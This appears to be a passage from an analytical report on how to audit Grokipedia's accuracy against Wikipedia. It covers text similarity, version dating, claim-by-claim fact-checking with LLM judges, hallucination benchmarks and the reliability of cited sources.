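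Articles on subjects that Wikipedia's editors list as controversial had changed more than others. Triedman and Mantzarlis found a mean similarity of 0.73 for these 2,056 articles and 0.82 for the rest. They also report that 93.1% of the controversial articles lacked the footer. The overall figure is 44%, not the 56% they compare it with, which is the share of articles that had the footer.

That difference accounts for much of the gap in similarity. If similarity depended only on the footer, the controversial articles would average

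0.931 × 0.77 + 0.069 × 0.90 ≈ 0.78

and articles in general about 0.84. The gap would be 0.06, or two-thirds of the 0.09 observed. This is a rough estimate, because the published averages do not quite fit together. It suggests that controversial articles differ mainly because Grok was more likely to write them afresh, and only partly because it departed further from Wikipedia when it did.

Similarity was also highest in an article's introduction and fell steadily towards the end. A checker who reads only the opening paragraphs will mostly see text close to Wikipedia's and may miss the parts that Grok wrote.

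### One changed word

A similarity score does not measure truth, and a small change can matter more than a large one. Compare these sentences:

- The vaccine caused fewer deaths than the disease.
- The vaccine caused more deaths than the disease.
- Fewer people died from the vaccine than from the illness.

The simplest way to score them is to count how often each word occurs and calculate the cosine similarity of the counts. The first two sentences score 0.90, although they contradict each other. The first and third mean nearly the same thing but score only 0.59. In a passage of 190 different words, replacing one would leave the score at 189/190, or 0.995.

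Embeddings are better than word counts for recognizing paraphrases, and may capture some of the difference between "fewer" and "more". But each embedding represents a whole chunk of text, so a single word has little effect on it. Triedman and Mantzarlis acknowledge that their method can miss single words that change how a reader interprets an event.

One of the controversial articles they classed as highly similar is about a Canadian convicted of child sexual abuse. Grokipedia kept most of Wikipedia's introduction but added a second arrest, further convictions and a release date. Those additions may be correct, but they are serious claims about a living person, and an auditor relying on the high similarity score would have no reason to check them.

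Scores from different methods also can't be compared. For articles they examined in February 2026, Saeed and Razniewski report a similarity of 0.493 between Grokipedia and Wikipedia, which they call high. They used a form of word counting that gives rare words more weight. The October scores of 0.77 and 0.90 come from a study that used a different scale, so the lower number isn't evidence that Grokipedia moved far away from Wikipedia in those four months.

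A word-by-word comparison, like those programmers use to find changes in code, works better for text that is mostly copied. It would mark "fewer" and "more", and the auditor could then check the altered and added statements instead of rereading everything. The comparison is of little use for text that Grok wrote afresh, because it marks nearly every word.

### Which Grokipedia

Grokipedia's text has also changed a great deal since its launch. Version 0.2 replaced the original version 0.1 on 21 November 2025, and version 0.3 followed on 30 September 2026. *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (Vlahos, Bied and De Bie, 2026) studied articles on 1,394 members of government around the world and found that the average length fell from about 15,500 words in version 0.1 to 6,500 in version 0.2.

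A change in length of this size affects any count of errors per article. At the rate Adair found in his own article, 5.7 per 1,000 words, the average long version would contain 88 errors and the average short one 37, even though the short one was written no more carefully.

It isn't clear that version 0.2 itself shortened the articles, because Vlahos and colleagues collected their version 0.2 text on 26 March 2026, twelve days after a major rewrite that came with no new version number. IT之家 describes version 0.3 as mainly a redesign. So the date an auditor collected an article is more informative than its version number. Even the date matters little during the editing freeze that Techdirt's *Elon Musk’s Grokipedia Quietly Stopped Updating In April* (2026) describes, since samples from May and August should contain nearly the same text.

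The only large test of the site since version 0.3 seems to be by Koch and Posztos (2026), in *Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum*. They measured political slant, not accuracy. This table gives the dates of the main checks:

| Check | Date of the Grokipedia text | Version on that date |
|---|---|---|
| Triedman and Mantzarlis | 28–30 October 2025 | 0.1 |
| Hadad and colleagues | Shortly after launch | 0.1 |
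| Koch and Posztos, first sample | 11–12 February 2026 | 0.2 |
| Saeed and Razniewski | 24 February 2026 | 0.2 |
| Vlahos and colleagues | 26 March 2026 | 0.2, after the rewrite |
| Koch and Posztos, second sample | 8 November 2026 | 0.3 |
| Adair | Published 2 November 2026 | Probably 0.3 |

Triedman and Mantzarlis's results on similarity and sources therefore all describe version 0.1. Vlahos and colleagues state that every earlier study of Grokipedia, including a comparison of political framing on six divisive topics, used that version. They overlooked at least one exception, a study by Saeed and Razniewski that examined the site in February.

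Some findings hold across versions. Koch and Posztos used a program that estimates how conservative a text's author seems. In February, Grokipedia's biographies of Republican politicians scored 0.126 further to the right than Wikipedia's, and in November the gap for the same politicians was 0.125. Auditors could only learn this by repeating the measurement, and nobody seems to have repeated an accuracy test across versions. The evidence on version 0.3's accuracy is little more than Adair's reading of two articles.

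The Wikipedia articles need a date too. If an auditor collects them months after the Grokipedia ones, ordinary updates will look like Grok's omissions. Grokipedia may also have changed Wikipedia. Bayer and Mitchsavl describe a study by Leung and Strumpf, two economists at Wake Forest University, who compared Wikipedia biographies that had a Grokipedia counterpart with similar ones that did not. In the three weeks after Grokipedia's launch, volunteers edited the biographies with a counterpart more, especially where the two encyclopedias' texts differed most. The study counted edits without assessing their quality, so it doesn't show whether Grokipedia's launch led to better Wikipedia articles.

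### AI-written text inside Wikipedia

Comparisons of this kind usually treat Wikipedia as human-written, which is no longer entirely true. The title of an earlier Signpost review estimates that "as many as 5%" of new English Wikipedia articles contain significant AI-generated content. That figure covers only new articles, a small part of English Wikipedia's seven million.

It also depends on software that tries to recognize generated text. Bayer and Mitchsavl summarize WETBench, a 2025 test of these detectors on Wikipedia-style writing in three languages. Detectors trained on examples were right 78% of the time on average. Those that needed no training averaged 58%, not far above a coin toss. The 5% estimate relied partly on Binoculars, a detector that needs no training. WETBench did not include Pangram, a commercial detector that the nonprofit Wiki Education found highly accurate on Wikipedia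 text.

Even 78% accuracy is too low for estimating a small share. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 new articles contain generated text and that a detector classifies articles with and without it correctly 78% of the time. It would flag 39 of the 50, but also 209 of the other 950. The estimate would be about 25% instead of 5%, and about five out of six flagged articles would contain no generated text. Researchers can set a detector to flag only the clearest cases, which reduces false alarms but misses more of the generated text.

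Since August 2025, English Wikipedia's administrators have been able to delete an article without the usual discussion if it shows clear signs of being unchecked language model output, such as citations to books that do not exist. In March 2026, the editors prohibited using language models to write or rewrite article text, except for light copyediting and translation. Both rules depend on editors recognizing machine-written text, so it is uncertain how much remains.

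*When the Commons Appropriates a Large Language Model* (2026) studies WikiVault, a language-model tool that Korean Wikipedia's editors use to work from English articles. One editor said that some references were hard to obtain in Korea, and that "ultimately, you have to trust" the English article's sources. An auditor should therefore not count agreement between the Korean and English editions as independent confirmation.

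Whether a person or a model wrote the text matters little to a reader choosing between Wikipedia and Grokipedia, but it matters to an auditor testing whether people write more accurate encyclopedias than models do. If 5% of the Wikipedia articles in a sample came from a model and had three times as many errors as the rest, they would raise Wikipedia's average number of errors by 10% and make people look slightly less accurate than they are. An auditor can avoid this by using versions of the articles from before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, but would then be judging old text.

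### Why to count copied and rewritten articles separately

Imagine an audit of 500 article pairs, of which 280 (56%) are mostly copied and 220 are rewritten. These error counts are invented:

| Articles | Pairs | Wikipedia errors | Grokipedia errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copied | 280 | 868 (3.1 per article) | 560 (2.0 per article) |
| Rewritten | 220 | 440 (2.0 per article) | 748 (3.4 per article) |
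| All | 500 | 1,308 (2.6 per article) | 1,308 (2.6 per article) |

Grok corrected about a third of the errors in the articles it copied, but the articles it rewrote have 70% more errors than Wikipedia's. These differences cancel out in the totals, so an auditor who looked only at the totals would conclude that the two works are equally accurate. The results would support using a model to proofread an encyclopedia, but not to write one.

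The two differences need not cancel out so exactly to mislead. The overall gap is an average of the gaps in the two groups, weighted by their shares:

overall gap = (share copied × gap in copied) + (share rewritten × gap in rewritten)

If Grok had changed nothing in the copied articles, the gap in errors there would be zero, and the gap of 1.4 errors in the rewritten articles would average out to 0.44 × 1.4, or about 0.6, across all articles. The experts would also have read 280 pairs of nearly identical articles without learning anything about how the works differ. It would be better to give them mostly rewritten pairs and check the copied ones for changes by computer.

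An auditor should sort articles by their text, because sorting by the footer would put the Mejia power station article in the wrong group. The shares also have to come from the same date as the articles. The 56% describes Grokipedia at its launch, and the site is now about seven times as large.

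## Accuracy judged claim by claim

Expert reviewers can read a few dozen articles, but Grokipedia has millions. To measure accuracy on a larger scale, researchers use software to break articles into single statements and have a language model check each one against evidence. This is cheap. Saeed and Razniewski spent about $3,500 on commercial models for the whole LLMpedia project, which included writing about a million articles and auditing a sample of them.

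### From an article to a list of verdicts

The first step is to rewrite the article, or part of it, as atomic claims that each state one fact. The sentence "Dmitry Mendeleev, born in Tobolsk in 1834, published his periodic table in 1869" contains three claims, and marking the whole sentence wrong wouldn't show whether it had one mistake or three. Each claim has to name its subject, because a checker who sees only "he was born in 1834" can't tell who "he" is.

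Next, software gathers evidence. In LLMpedia's audit, it searched only for the subject's name so that the article could not influence which evidence was found. Searching for the exact words of a false claim, for example, might find a page that repeats it. An LLM judge then compares each claim with the evidence and labels it supported, refuted or insufficient.

This approach became standard after *FActScore* (2023), a paper by Min and colleagues. Their score for one text is

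supported claims / all claims

and a model's score is the average over the texts it agrees to write. They used Wikipedia as evidence and had only two verdicts, supported and not supported, so a claim that Wikipedia contradicts lowers the score exactly as much as one it never mentions. As Saeed and Razniewski recount, two methods from 2024 changed parts of this. SAFE used Google Search in place of Wikipedia, which reaches more subjects but also brings in worse pages. VeriScore kept only claims that someone could verify, and added a third verdict to separate contradiction from silence.

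*OpenFActScore* (2025), an open-source version of the original method, lists three assumptions behind it: whether the evidence supports a claim is never disputable, every claim matters equally, and the evidence never contradicts itself. The second is false for an encyclopedia, because falsely calling a living person a criminal is a worse error than getting a village's population wrong, yet the method penalizes both equally.

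### True, false and unverifiable rates

Suppose a judge checks N claims from an article and finds S supported, R refuted and U insufficient. Saeed and Razniewski calculate four rates:

- true rate = S / N
- false rate = R / N
- unverifiable rate = U / N
- precision = S / (S + R)

The first three add up to 100%. Precision leaves out the insufficient claims, so it is the share of settled claims that the evidence confirmed. (The FActScore paper uses "precision" for what is here the true rate.)

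Saeed and Razniewski show the verdicts on ten claims from LLMpedia's article about the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics. Using Wikipedia as evidence, the judge rated four claims supported, none refuted and six insufficient. The true rate is therefore 40% (4/10), the false rate is 0%, the unverifiable rate is 60%, and precision is 100% (4/4). If Wikipedia had contradicted one of the six insufficient claims, the false rate would have been 10% and precision 80% (4/5).

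When the judge used other websites as evidence, it found support for five of the six unsettled claims. If a claim counts as true when either kind of evidence supports it, the same article's true rate rises from 40% to 90%, so the rate depends on the evidence used as well as on the article.

Saeed and Razniewski calculate the rates for each article, then average them across the encyclopedia. An article with few settled claims therefore affects precision as much as one with many. Suppose one article has nine supported claims and one insufficient, and another has one supported, one refuted and eight insufficient. Their precisions are 100% and 50%, which average 75%, although 10 of the 11 settled claims are supported. Averaging by article explains why LLMpedia's reported precision, 97.1%, is lower than the 98.3% calculated from its average true and false rates.

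### How the LLMpedia audit worked

OpenAI's gpt-5-mini, a small model that newer ones have since overtaken, wrote about a million of LLMpedia's 1.3 million articles. A DeepSeek model and a Llama model wrote about 120,000 each in the general runs. The public audit covers 20,092 claims about 2,010 subjects. An even smaller OpenAI model, gpt-4.1-nano, both extracted and judged the claims. It was instructed to take up to ten from each article and to skip opinions, vague statements and anything hedged.

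The first tier of evidence was the full Wikipedia article on the subject. The second was the web, where software read up to three pages per subject, preferring sites with high quality scores. Saeed and Razniewski scored 133 domains themselves, including Britannica (100), Reuters (94) and WebMD (72), and blocked Wikipedia, social media and search engines. The software fetched full pages only from sites that scored at least 60. Anyone can register a .org address. Unlisted sites with addresses ending in .edu, .gov or .org nevertheless received 70 by default, so the second tier was not limited to the 133 chosen domains.

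The judge's most important instruction was to mark a claim as insufficient, not refuted, when the evidence didn't address it. For example, the claim that a school opened in 1920 is refuted by evidence that it opened in 1850, but the verdict is insufficient if the evidence mentions only that the school is in Paris. Software then changed refuted verdicts to insufficient if their explanations contained phrases such as "does not mention", which affected 2.3% of refuted verdicts.

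### What an unverifiable claim might be

For the main result, Saeed and Razniewski drew 1,000 of gpt-5-mini's articles at random. Wikipedia had an article on 567 of the subjects. In gpt-5-mini's articles on those subjects, the judge found 68.4% of claims supported and 1.2% refuted, with insufficient evidence for the other 30.5%. Of the 433 subjects missing from Wikipedia, 311 had usable evidence on the web. For those 311, the judge found 57.6% of claims supported and 0.6% refuted, with insufficient evidence for 41.8%.

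Even if the judge made no mistakes, the share of false claims in the first result could be anywhere from 1.2% (if every insufficient claim is true) to 31.7% (if every one is false). Invented claims are especially likely to be judged insufficient. If a model makes up a year of death for an obscure botanist, there is probably no page with the right year to contradict it. The false rate therefore mainly counts mistakes about things that somebody else has written down.

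An article could confuse two people and still have a false rate near zero. Grokipedia, for example, merged two men named Bill Adair into one article. If a search for his name returned a page about the baseball player, the claim that he managed the Chicago White Sox would be rated supported. The claim that he founded PolitiFact would be rated insufficient rather than false, because a page about a baseball player is unlikely to mention PolitiFact.

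Saeed and Razniewski are inconsistent about what the unverifiable claims are. In their later paper they write that these may be either little-known facts or plausible hallucinations, and that "the evidence cannot tell". But they also conclude that the model does not assert more falsehoods about remote subjects, based on how the rates change with distance from Vannevar Bush, the subject LLMpedia started from. One link away from him, 94.0% of claims were true and 4.0% were unverifiable. Six links away, where the subjects are more obscure, 56.0% were true and 43.0% were unverifiable. The false rate never exceeded 2%. Their data can't establish this conclusion, because the rates would change in much the same way if the model invented more about obscure subjects and there was also less evidence to contradict it.

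The 68.4% figure is more than 21 percentage points below gpt-5-mini's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam for language models. Every MMLU question has an answer in the key, but Wikipedia lacked the information to check 30.5% of the claims. The gap therefore shows that exam scores are a poor guide to how much of an article a reader could confirm, but it doesn't show that the model is wrong that much more often when it writes.

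The false rate also varied more than the 1.2% figure suggests. In a preliminary test on 500 other articles, the same model with the same settings had a true rate of 89.5% and a false rate of 4.5%. Letting the model reason for longer before writing raised the false rate to 8.2%, which Saeed and Razniewski attributed to extra speculative detail.

### LLMpedia against Grokipedia

Saeed and Razniewski then compared LLMpedia with Grokipedia. They took 1,000 of the most-edited subjects on English Wikipedia that Grokipedia also covered, downloaded Grokipedia's articles on 24 February 2026, and had gpt-5-mini write its own from memory. The judge checked up to ten claims from each article:

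| | LLMpedia, Wikipedia evidence | Grokipedia, Wikipedia evidence | LLMpedia, web evidence | Grokipedia, web evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True rate | 86.0% | 79.1% | 76.3% | 73.4% |
| False rate | 0.8% | 1.8% | 0.7% | 1.7% |
| Unverifiable rate | 13.3% | 19.1% | 23.0% | 24.9% |
| Precision | 98.6% | 97.3% | 98.8% | 97.0% |

LLMpedia did better on every measure. The spread among articles gives rough 95% margins, assuming that all 1,000 pairs had evidence and that the two sets of articles varied independently. LLMpedia's true rate was higher by 6.9 ± 2.7 points on Wikipedia evidence and by 2.9 ± 2.8 points on web evidence, where the interval barely excludes zero. Its false rate was 1.0 point lower with either kind of evidence, a clearer difference because the margins were about half a point or less.

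Grokipedia's wording was much closer to Wikipedia's than LLMpedia's was, with a similarity score of 0.493 against 0.256. Saeed and Razniewski call this the retrieval trap. They argue that following Wikipedia closely may make text look dependable but does not make it more accurate, because a program that retrieves and rewrites Wikipedia's text can introduce errors, for example by confusing people or places with the same name.

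The encyclopedia with wording more similar to Wikipedia's had the lower true rate, which is a convincing reason not to treat similarity as a sign of truth. This doesn't show that following Wikipedia makes an article worse, because the two encyclopedias also differ in their models, methods and article length. Comparing the Grokipedia articles closest to Wikipedia with those furthest from it would test that idea better.

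Saeed and Razniewski tested their own system, using a judge and a procedure they chose. The writer and the judge were both OpenAI models, so they may have learned some of the same mistakes, although the judge was instructed to rely on the evidence. However, the researchers released the prompts, articles and verdicts, so others can recheck them.

The choice of subjects probably helped LLMpedia more than the choice of judge did. Wikipedia's most-edited articles mostly cover widely discussed subjects, which suit a model writing from memory. LLMpedia's true rate was 86.0% on these subjects but 68.4% in the random sample. Retrieval should help most with obscure subjects, but the comparison included few of them.

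### Ten claims from a long article

LLMpedia's articles in this test averaged 2,016 words and Grokipedia's averaged 7,376. Ten claims are about one for every 200 words of LLMpedia and one for every 740 of Grokipedia.

If the judge had picked claims at random, the averages over 1,000 articles would still be fair, though the result for any one article would be nearly useless. At a false rate of 1.8%, the chance that ten random claims include at least one false one is

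1 − (1 − 0.018)¹⁰ ≈ 0.17

About five in six such articles would appear free of errors. But the instructions required ten distinct claims without specifying where in the article to find them. A model could easily take most of them from the opening paragraphs, and the judge might then never see errors further down. To avoid this, an auditor could choose passages at random and extract every claim from each.

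The rates also don't count omissions. Min and colleagues acknowledge in the *FActScore* paper that a model can raise its score by writing fewer facts or declining to answer.

Article length greatly affects how many supported and false claims a reader sees. Suppose both encyclopedias contain one checkable claim every 20 words, and the rates measured on Wikipedia evidence hold for the whole article. An average LLMpedia article would then have about 87 supported claims and one false one, while an average Grokipedia article would have about 292 supported claims and between six and seven false ones. LLMpedia's article would be better for someone who wants a quick and dependable summary, but Grokipedia's would have more than three times as many supported claims.

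### When Wikipedia is the answer key

Checking claims against Wikipedia rewards agreement with Wikipedia, even when Wikipedia is wrong. Suppose Wikipedia says Mendeleev was the 14th child in his family, but he was the 13th. The judge would mark Grok's claim as supported if it repeated the mistake and refuted if it gave the correct number.

Suppose that 2% of Wikipedia's claims are wrong. An exact copy would have a false rate of 0%, while an encyclopedia that corrected all of those claims and changed nothing else would have a false rate of 2%, higher than Grokipedia's 1.8%. A correct detail added from an obscure source that no Wikipedia editor has used will usually count as insufficient, and Adair found such details in Grokipedia.

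This bias can't explain LLMpedia's lead, because it should favor the encyclopedia with more text from Wikipedia. Some of Grokipedia's unverifiable claims may still be true information that Wikipedia lacks. When the judge used web evidence instead, Grokipedia's true rate fell by 5.7 points and LLMpedia's by 9.7. Grokipedia's smaller drop is consistent with it having more material that appears elsewhere on the web but not in Wikipedia.

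It is hard to measure how often Wikipedia is wrong, but researchers can look for passages that contradict each other. Semnani, Burapacheep and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models*, built a program called CLAIRE to do this. Given a fact from one article, CLAIRE searches the rest of Wikipedia for passages that might contradict it. It also looks up unfamiliar terms and tries to distinguish people or things that share a name. It then scores how likely a contradiction is, and people check what it finds.

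The researchers ran CLAIRE on 700 random facts from English Wikipedia as it stood on 1 November 2024. It flagged 44 as contradictory, and manual checks confirmed 23, or 3.3% of the sample (±1.7 percentage points at 99% confidence). The researchers also describe a contradiction from a separate fact-checking dataset. François de Bourbon-Montpensier received the title of Duke of Châtellerault in 1515, but a table elsewhere in Wikipedia dates the title's creation to 1492, the year he was born.

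Over half of the contradictions in a larger collection of 331, mostly from Wikipedia's more important subjects, involved numbers. Nearly a quarter of all contradictions were between numbers, often years, that differed by one. About a tenth came from different definitions of the same term, so both statements might be defensible.

The 3.3% is a minimum estimate for contradictions, because CLAIRE can miss some. The error rate could be lower or higher, because the sampled fact may be the correct one when two articles disagree, and the count leaves out mistakes that no other article contradicts. Contradictions at this rate still undermine the assumption that the evidence is consistent. LLMpedia's judge avoided many of these conflicts by reading only the subject's own Wikipedia article, but when that article had the fact wrong, the verdict was wrong too. Such mistakes could matter because the false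 rates of Grokipedia and LLMpedia differ by only one percentage point. If each work had about 10,000 claims in the test, the judge refuted roughly 260 in all, few enough for people to recheck every one.

### When the judge is wrong

When false claims are rare, even a very good judge can badly distort the reported false rate. Suppose 12 of 1,000 claims are false (1.2%), and the judge catches all 12 but also wrongly refutes 1% of the 988 sound claims, or about 10. It will then report 22 false claims, a rate of 2.2%. The judge is right on 99% of the claims, yet the rate it reports is nearly double the real one, and almost half of its refuted verdicts are wrong.

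In general, if f is the real false rate, c the share of false claims that the judge catches and e the share of sound claims that it wrongly refutes, then

reported false rate = c × f + e × (1 − f)

A judge that also missed half of the false claims would report about 1.6% of claims as false. That is closer to the real 1.2%, even though the judge is worse, because the false claims it misses partly offset the true claims it wrongly marks as false.

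CLAIRE's results show that false alarms at this level are realistic. It flagged 21 of the 677 facts for which people confirmed no contradiction, or 3.1%. Its task was harder than that of LLMpedia's judge because it searched all of Wikipedia, and it used an older model. Semnani and colleagues found that such programs often confuse two things with the same name. The programs also treat rounded numbers as errors, compare facts from different periods, and mistake a report of what somebody believes for a statement that it is true.

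In the comparison with Grokipedia, LLMpedia's judge refuted only 0.8% of LLMpedia's claims on Wikipedia evidence, so its false alarm rate on those articles could hardly have exceeded 0.8%. If it wrongly refuted 0.5% of the sound claims in both works and caught every false one, the real false rates would be about 0.3% for LLMpedia and 1.3% for Grokipedia. The gap would still be one point, but Grokipedia's rate would be more than four times LLMpedia's instead of a little over twice. If the judge made more mistakes on Grokipedia, perhaps because its claims were more complicated, the real gap would be smaller. It would disappear if the false alarm rates were 0.5% for LLMpedia and 1.5% for Grokipedia.

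Saeed and Razniewski had a human annotator check 99 of their judge's verdicts based on Wikipedia evidence, 33 each of supported, refuted and insufficient. The annotator agreed with 29 of the supported verdicts, 27 of the refuted and 31 of the insufficient, and so disagreed with about one refuted verdict in five. In a smaller check of 30 verdicts based on web evidence, agreement on the refuted ones was 70%.

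They argue that the disagreements largely cancel out, because the annotator's totals (37 supported, 24 refuted and 38 insufficient) were close to the judge's 33 of each. These figures must contain a mistake, since an annotator who agreed with 27 of the judge's refuted verdicts cannot have given only 24. Even with correct totals, the argument would be weak, because refuted verdicts made up a third of the annotator's sample but only 1.2% of the verdicts in the random sample of articles. Errors that balance in one sample need not balance in the other. If just one of the 33 claims the judge marked as supported were false, it would scale up to 1/33 of 68.4%, or 2.1% of all claims, which is more than the reported false rate.

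The human check therefore reasonably supports the finding that most claims were either supported or unverifiable, but it is much too small to confirm a false rate of 1.2%. To confirm that rate, an auditor would need people to recheck several hundred "supported" verdicts for errors the judge missed.

### How often newer models guess

The unverifiable claims in an article may be knowledge or guesses, and an audit of this kind can't easily separate them. A quiz can do better, because every question has a known answer. The testing firm Artificial Analysis runs one called AA-Omniscience, with difficult factual questions on subjects such as law, health and software. It gives each model a hallucination rate:

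wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + refusals)

The rate measures how often a model answers wrongly when it fails to give a correct answer, not the share of all its answers that are wrong.

This rate varied widely among leading models in autumn 2026. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for its GPT-6.2 Sol, both at their highest effort setting. The lowest rate on the results page for Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* is 4%, for two Google models, Gemini 4 Carbon at medium effort and Gemini 4 Argon at high effort.

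Because the rate covers only the questions that a model didn't answer correctly, it doesn't show how much the model knows or how many wrong answers it gives overall. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, had the third-lowest rate, at 8%. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 answered 79% of the questions correctly, more than any other model, and had a net score of 67. The net score subtracts wrong answers from correct ones, so it answered about 12% of the questions wrongly, which is more than half of the 21% that it didn't get right. A hypothetical model that knows 40% of the answers and guesses wrongly on 4% of the rest would give only two or three wrong answers per 100 questions, but would leave nearly 58 without a full answer. If it wrote an encyclopedia, it would make fewer mistakes than Claude Fable 5.2 but leave far more gaps.

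Models have improved quickly on this test. When Artificial Analysis (2025) introduced it in November 2025, the best models had net scores just above zero, meaning they gave barely more correct answers than wrong ones. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that OpenAI's hallucination rate had fallen from 92% to 51% with GPT-6 Astra. The firm removed many easier questions in October, so GPT-6.2 Astra's higher rate of 59% doesn't show that OpenAI's models got worse.

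With differences this large, a publisher could change how often its encyclopedia contains guesses by switching to another model. LLMpedia's rates are for gpt-5-mini writing from memory in early 2026, and there is little reason to expect the same rates from a newer model or from one that retrieves web pages before it writes. The quiz scores can't replace an audit, because a model that declines to say where someone was born might still give a birthplace when asked for a complete biography.

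## Citations: whether the source is sound and says what is claimed

Saeed and Razniewski's judge checked Grokipedia's claims against evidence from elsewhere instead of the sources in its footnotes. A reader who doubts a sentence is more likely to start with its footnote. The two checks can disagree because a citation may be useless even when the sentence is true, and a false sentence may accurately repeat a source that is wrong.

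### Five questions about a citation

A sound citation has to pass several tests. The source must exist, readers must be able to reach it, and it must support the sentence. It should also be generally reliable and independent of whoever made the claim it is supposed to confirm. A citation can fail one of these tests and still seem to pass the others, though people tend to treat them as a single test.

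A made-up citation may name an excellent journal. Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’* describes an editorial with 31 references, at least nine of which cited nonexistent articles or gave the wrong journal or authors. Some credited real scholars with articles they hadn't written. A program that only rated the journals would have missed these errors. Retraction Watch also reports an audit of nearly 2.5 million biomedical papers, which found fabricated references in one in 277 papers from 2026.

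Grok may be less prone than most models to inventing references. *How Similar Are Grokipedia and Wikipedia?* (Yasseri and Mohammadi, 2025) mentions a test in which Grok was one of the few models that invented none, although about 40% of the references it gave had incomplete or inaccurate details, such as the year or the journal.

A real source can be hard to obtain. The best account of an obscure botanist may be a book that only three university libraries own. The book may support every sentence that cites it, but most readers have no practical way to check.

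A citation failed to support its claim in Grokipedia's article on the Canadian singer Feist. Tuquero found that Grok had copied Wikipedia's article and added a line saying that her father died in May 2021. The citation led to a ranking of Canadian indie rock songs that Vice published in 2017, when he was still alive. The page exists and anyone can open it, but it is too old to support the sentence. Tuquero didn't say that the date of death was wrong, so the sentence may well be true.

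Several citations in the article on Adele's song "Hello" led to Instagram reels with secondhand, unattributed information. Even if a reel contains exactly what the article says, it is too unreliable to give readers much reason to believe the claim.

Lack of independence is the hardest fault to see. *GEO-Flag* (2026) is about generative engine optimization, the practice of writing web pages so that AI systems will pick them up. Such a page can be genuine, open to everyone and directly relevant, because somebody created it to support the claim. The paper also shows how a broad label can obscure what was checked. Its "verifiability" label combines the publisher's accountability with whether the page opens. According to a footnote, it doesn't cover whether the page supports the claim, so the Vice ranking could score quite well.

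AI-written encyclopedias sometimes cite themselves. *Epistemic Substitution* (Mehdizadeh, Khazaee and Hilbert, 2026) found 269 citations to Grokipedia in 29 of the 1,000 Grokipedia articles collected in September 2026. At launch, some of Grokipedia's other citations led to conversations with Grok. *Wiki Live Challenge* (2026) tested AI agents that were told to write Wikipedia-style articles without using Wikipedia's own article on the subject. Perplexity's agent still cited that article for 34% of its statements, and one of Google's did so for 23%, while Grok's never did. The Wikipedia citations probably supported their statements well, but an auditor would learn little from comparing those drafts with Wikipedia.

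### How the sources rate

Triedman and Mantzarlis rated the sources in their copy of Grokipedia by web domain, such as nytimes.com. Their main standard was the perennial sources list, which English Wikipedia's editors keep for publications whose reliability they have often debated. It sorts 880 domains into categories that include "generally reliable", "generally unreliable" and "blacklisted". Sites are usually blacklisted because people have persistently spammed links to them, and Wikipedia's software blocks most new links to those sites. The researchers also used a set of quality scores, from 0 to 1, that Hause Lin and colleagues published in 2023.

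| | Wikipedia | Grokipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Citations to generally reliable sources | 12.7% | 7.7% |
| Citations to generally unreliable sources | 2.9% | 5.4% |
| Citations to blacklisted sources | 0.04% | 0.1% |
| Articles citing at least one blacklisted source | 0.6% | 5.5% |
| Citations to domains that Lin and colleagues score 0.6 or more | 27.4% | 21.3% |
| Citations to domains that they score 0.2 or less | about 0.01% | 0.03% |

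Grokipedia does worse on every row. The ninefold difference in articles with a blacklisted source partly reflects Grokipedia's larger number of citations, since each extra citation is another chance to include a bad one. Before rounding, blacklisted sites' share of citations was 3.75 times as large on Grokipedia as on Wikipedia, and Grokipedia had almost twice as many citations. Together, these give about 7.5 times as many blacklisted citations per article, which is close to the ninefold difference.

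More than nine-tenths of the Grokipedia articles that cited a blacklisted source were ones that Grok had rewritten, which lack the Wikipedia footer. Among the rewritten articles, 11.7% cited a blacklisted source, compared with 0.9% of Wikipedia's articles on the same subjects.

On subjects that Wikipedia's editors list as controversial, 85.5% of Grokipedia's articles cited a generally unreliable source and 21.7% a blacklisted one. The 85.5% is less dramatic than it looks. Generally unreliable sources make up 5.4% of Grokipedia's citations overall, so an article with 35 citations, chosen no worse than usual, would have a good chance of including at least one:

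1 − (1 − 0.054)³⁵ ≈ 0.86

Among articles on the same controversial subjects, 6.4% of Grokipedia's cited a domain from the lowest band of Lin and colleagues' scores, compared with 1.9% of Wikipedia's. These figures don't adjust for the number of citations in each article, and a long article on a controversial subject can easily have more than 35.

Grokipedia also cited Stormfront, a white nationalist forum, 42 times and the conspiracy website InfoWars 34 times. Wikipedia cited neither. In a preview of the study for Indicator, an online publication, Mantzarlis counted 2.6 million citations, 6.0% of the total, to domains that Wikipedia's editors rate generally unreliable, deprecated or blacklisted. That implies a total of about 43 million citations, of which Stormfront and InfoWars together account for about one in 570,000. Grokipedia evidently did not reliably exclude such sites, but citations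 this rare are of almost no use for judging a typical article.

Even a citation to InfoWars can be appropriate. Grokipedia's article on the "Clinton body count", a conspiracy theory about deaths linked to Bill and Hillary Clinton, cites InfoWars to show that the site has published lists of such deaths. Triedman and Mantzarlis complain that Grokipedia doesn't warn readers about InfoWars's reliability.

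### Whether the ratings are fair

Wikipedia's editors wrote the perennial sources list and remove citations that go against it, so Wikipedia's good score partly measures how well it follows its own rules. Some critics object to the rules themselves. DiResta reports in *Source Wars and Bespoke Realities* that Larry Sanger sees partisan bias as the reason editors accept CNN and *The Washington Post* but avoid right-wing outlets such as The Federalist and The Epoch Times. He wants Wikipedia to abolish what he calls "source blacklists".

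Wikipedia's editors didn't set Lin and colleagues' scores, which also favor Wikipedia, so the result doesn't depend on one community's list. Triedman and Mantzarlis call the scores "crowd-sourced" in one place, but elsewhere explain that they combine several sets of expert ratings of news sites. But professional raters may share many of the editors' assumptions about good journalism, so their agreement won't persuade someone who thinks both groups lean the same way. That objection has some merit in the case of The Federalist, but very little in the case of Stormfront.

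A more practical weakness is that most citations have no rating. The three perennial categories in the table cover about 16% of Wikipedia's citations and 13% of Grokipedia's. The list leaves out sources that editors haven't argued over, which can be anything from a specialist journal to a hobbyist's website. Among citations in the three categories, 81% of Wikipedia's are generally reliable, compared with 58% of Grokipedia's, so unrated sources don't explain Grokipedia's lower share of reliable ones. Still, without ratings, nobody knows the quality of most of either encyclopedia's sources.

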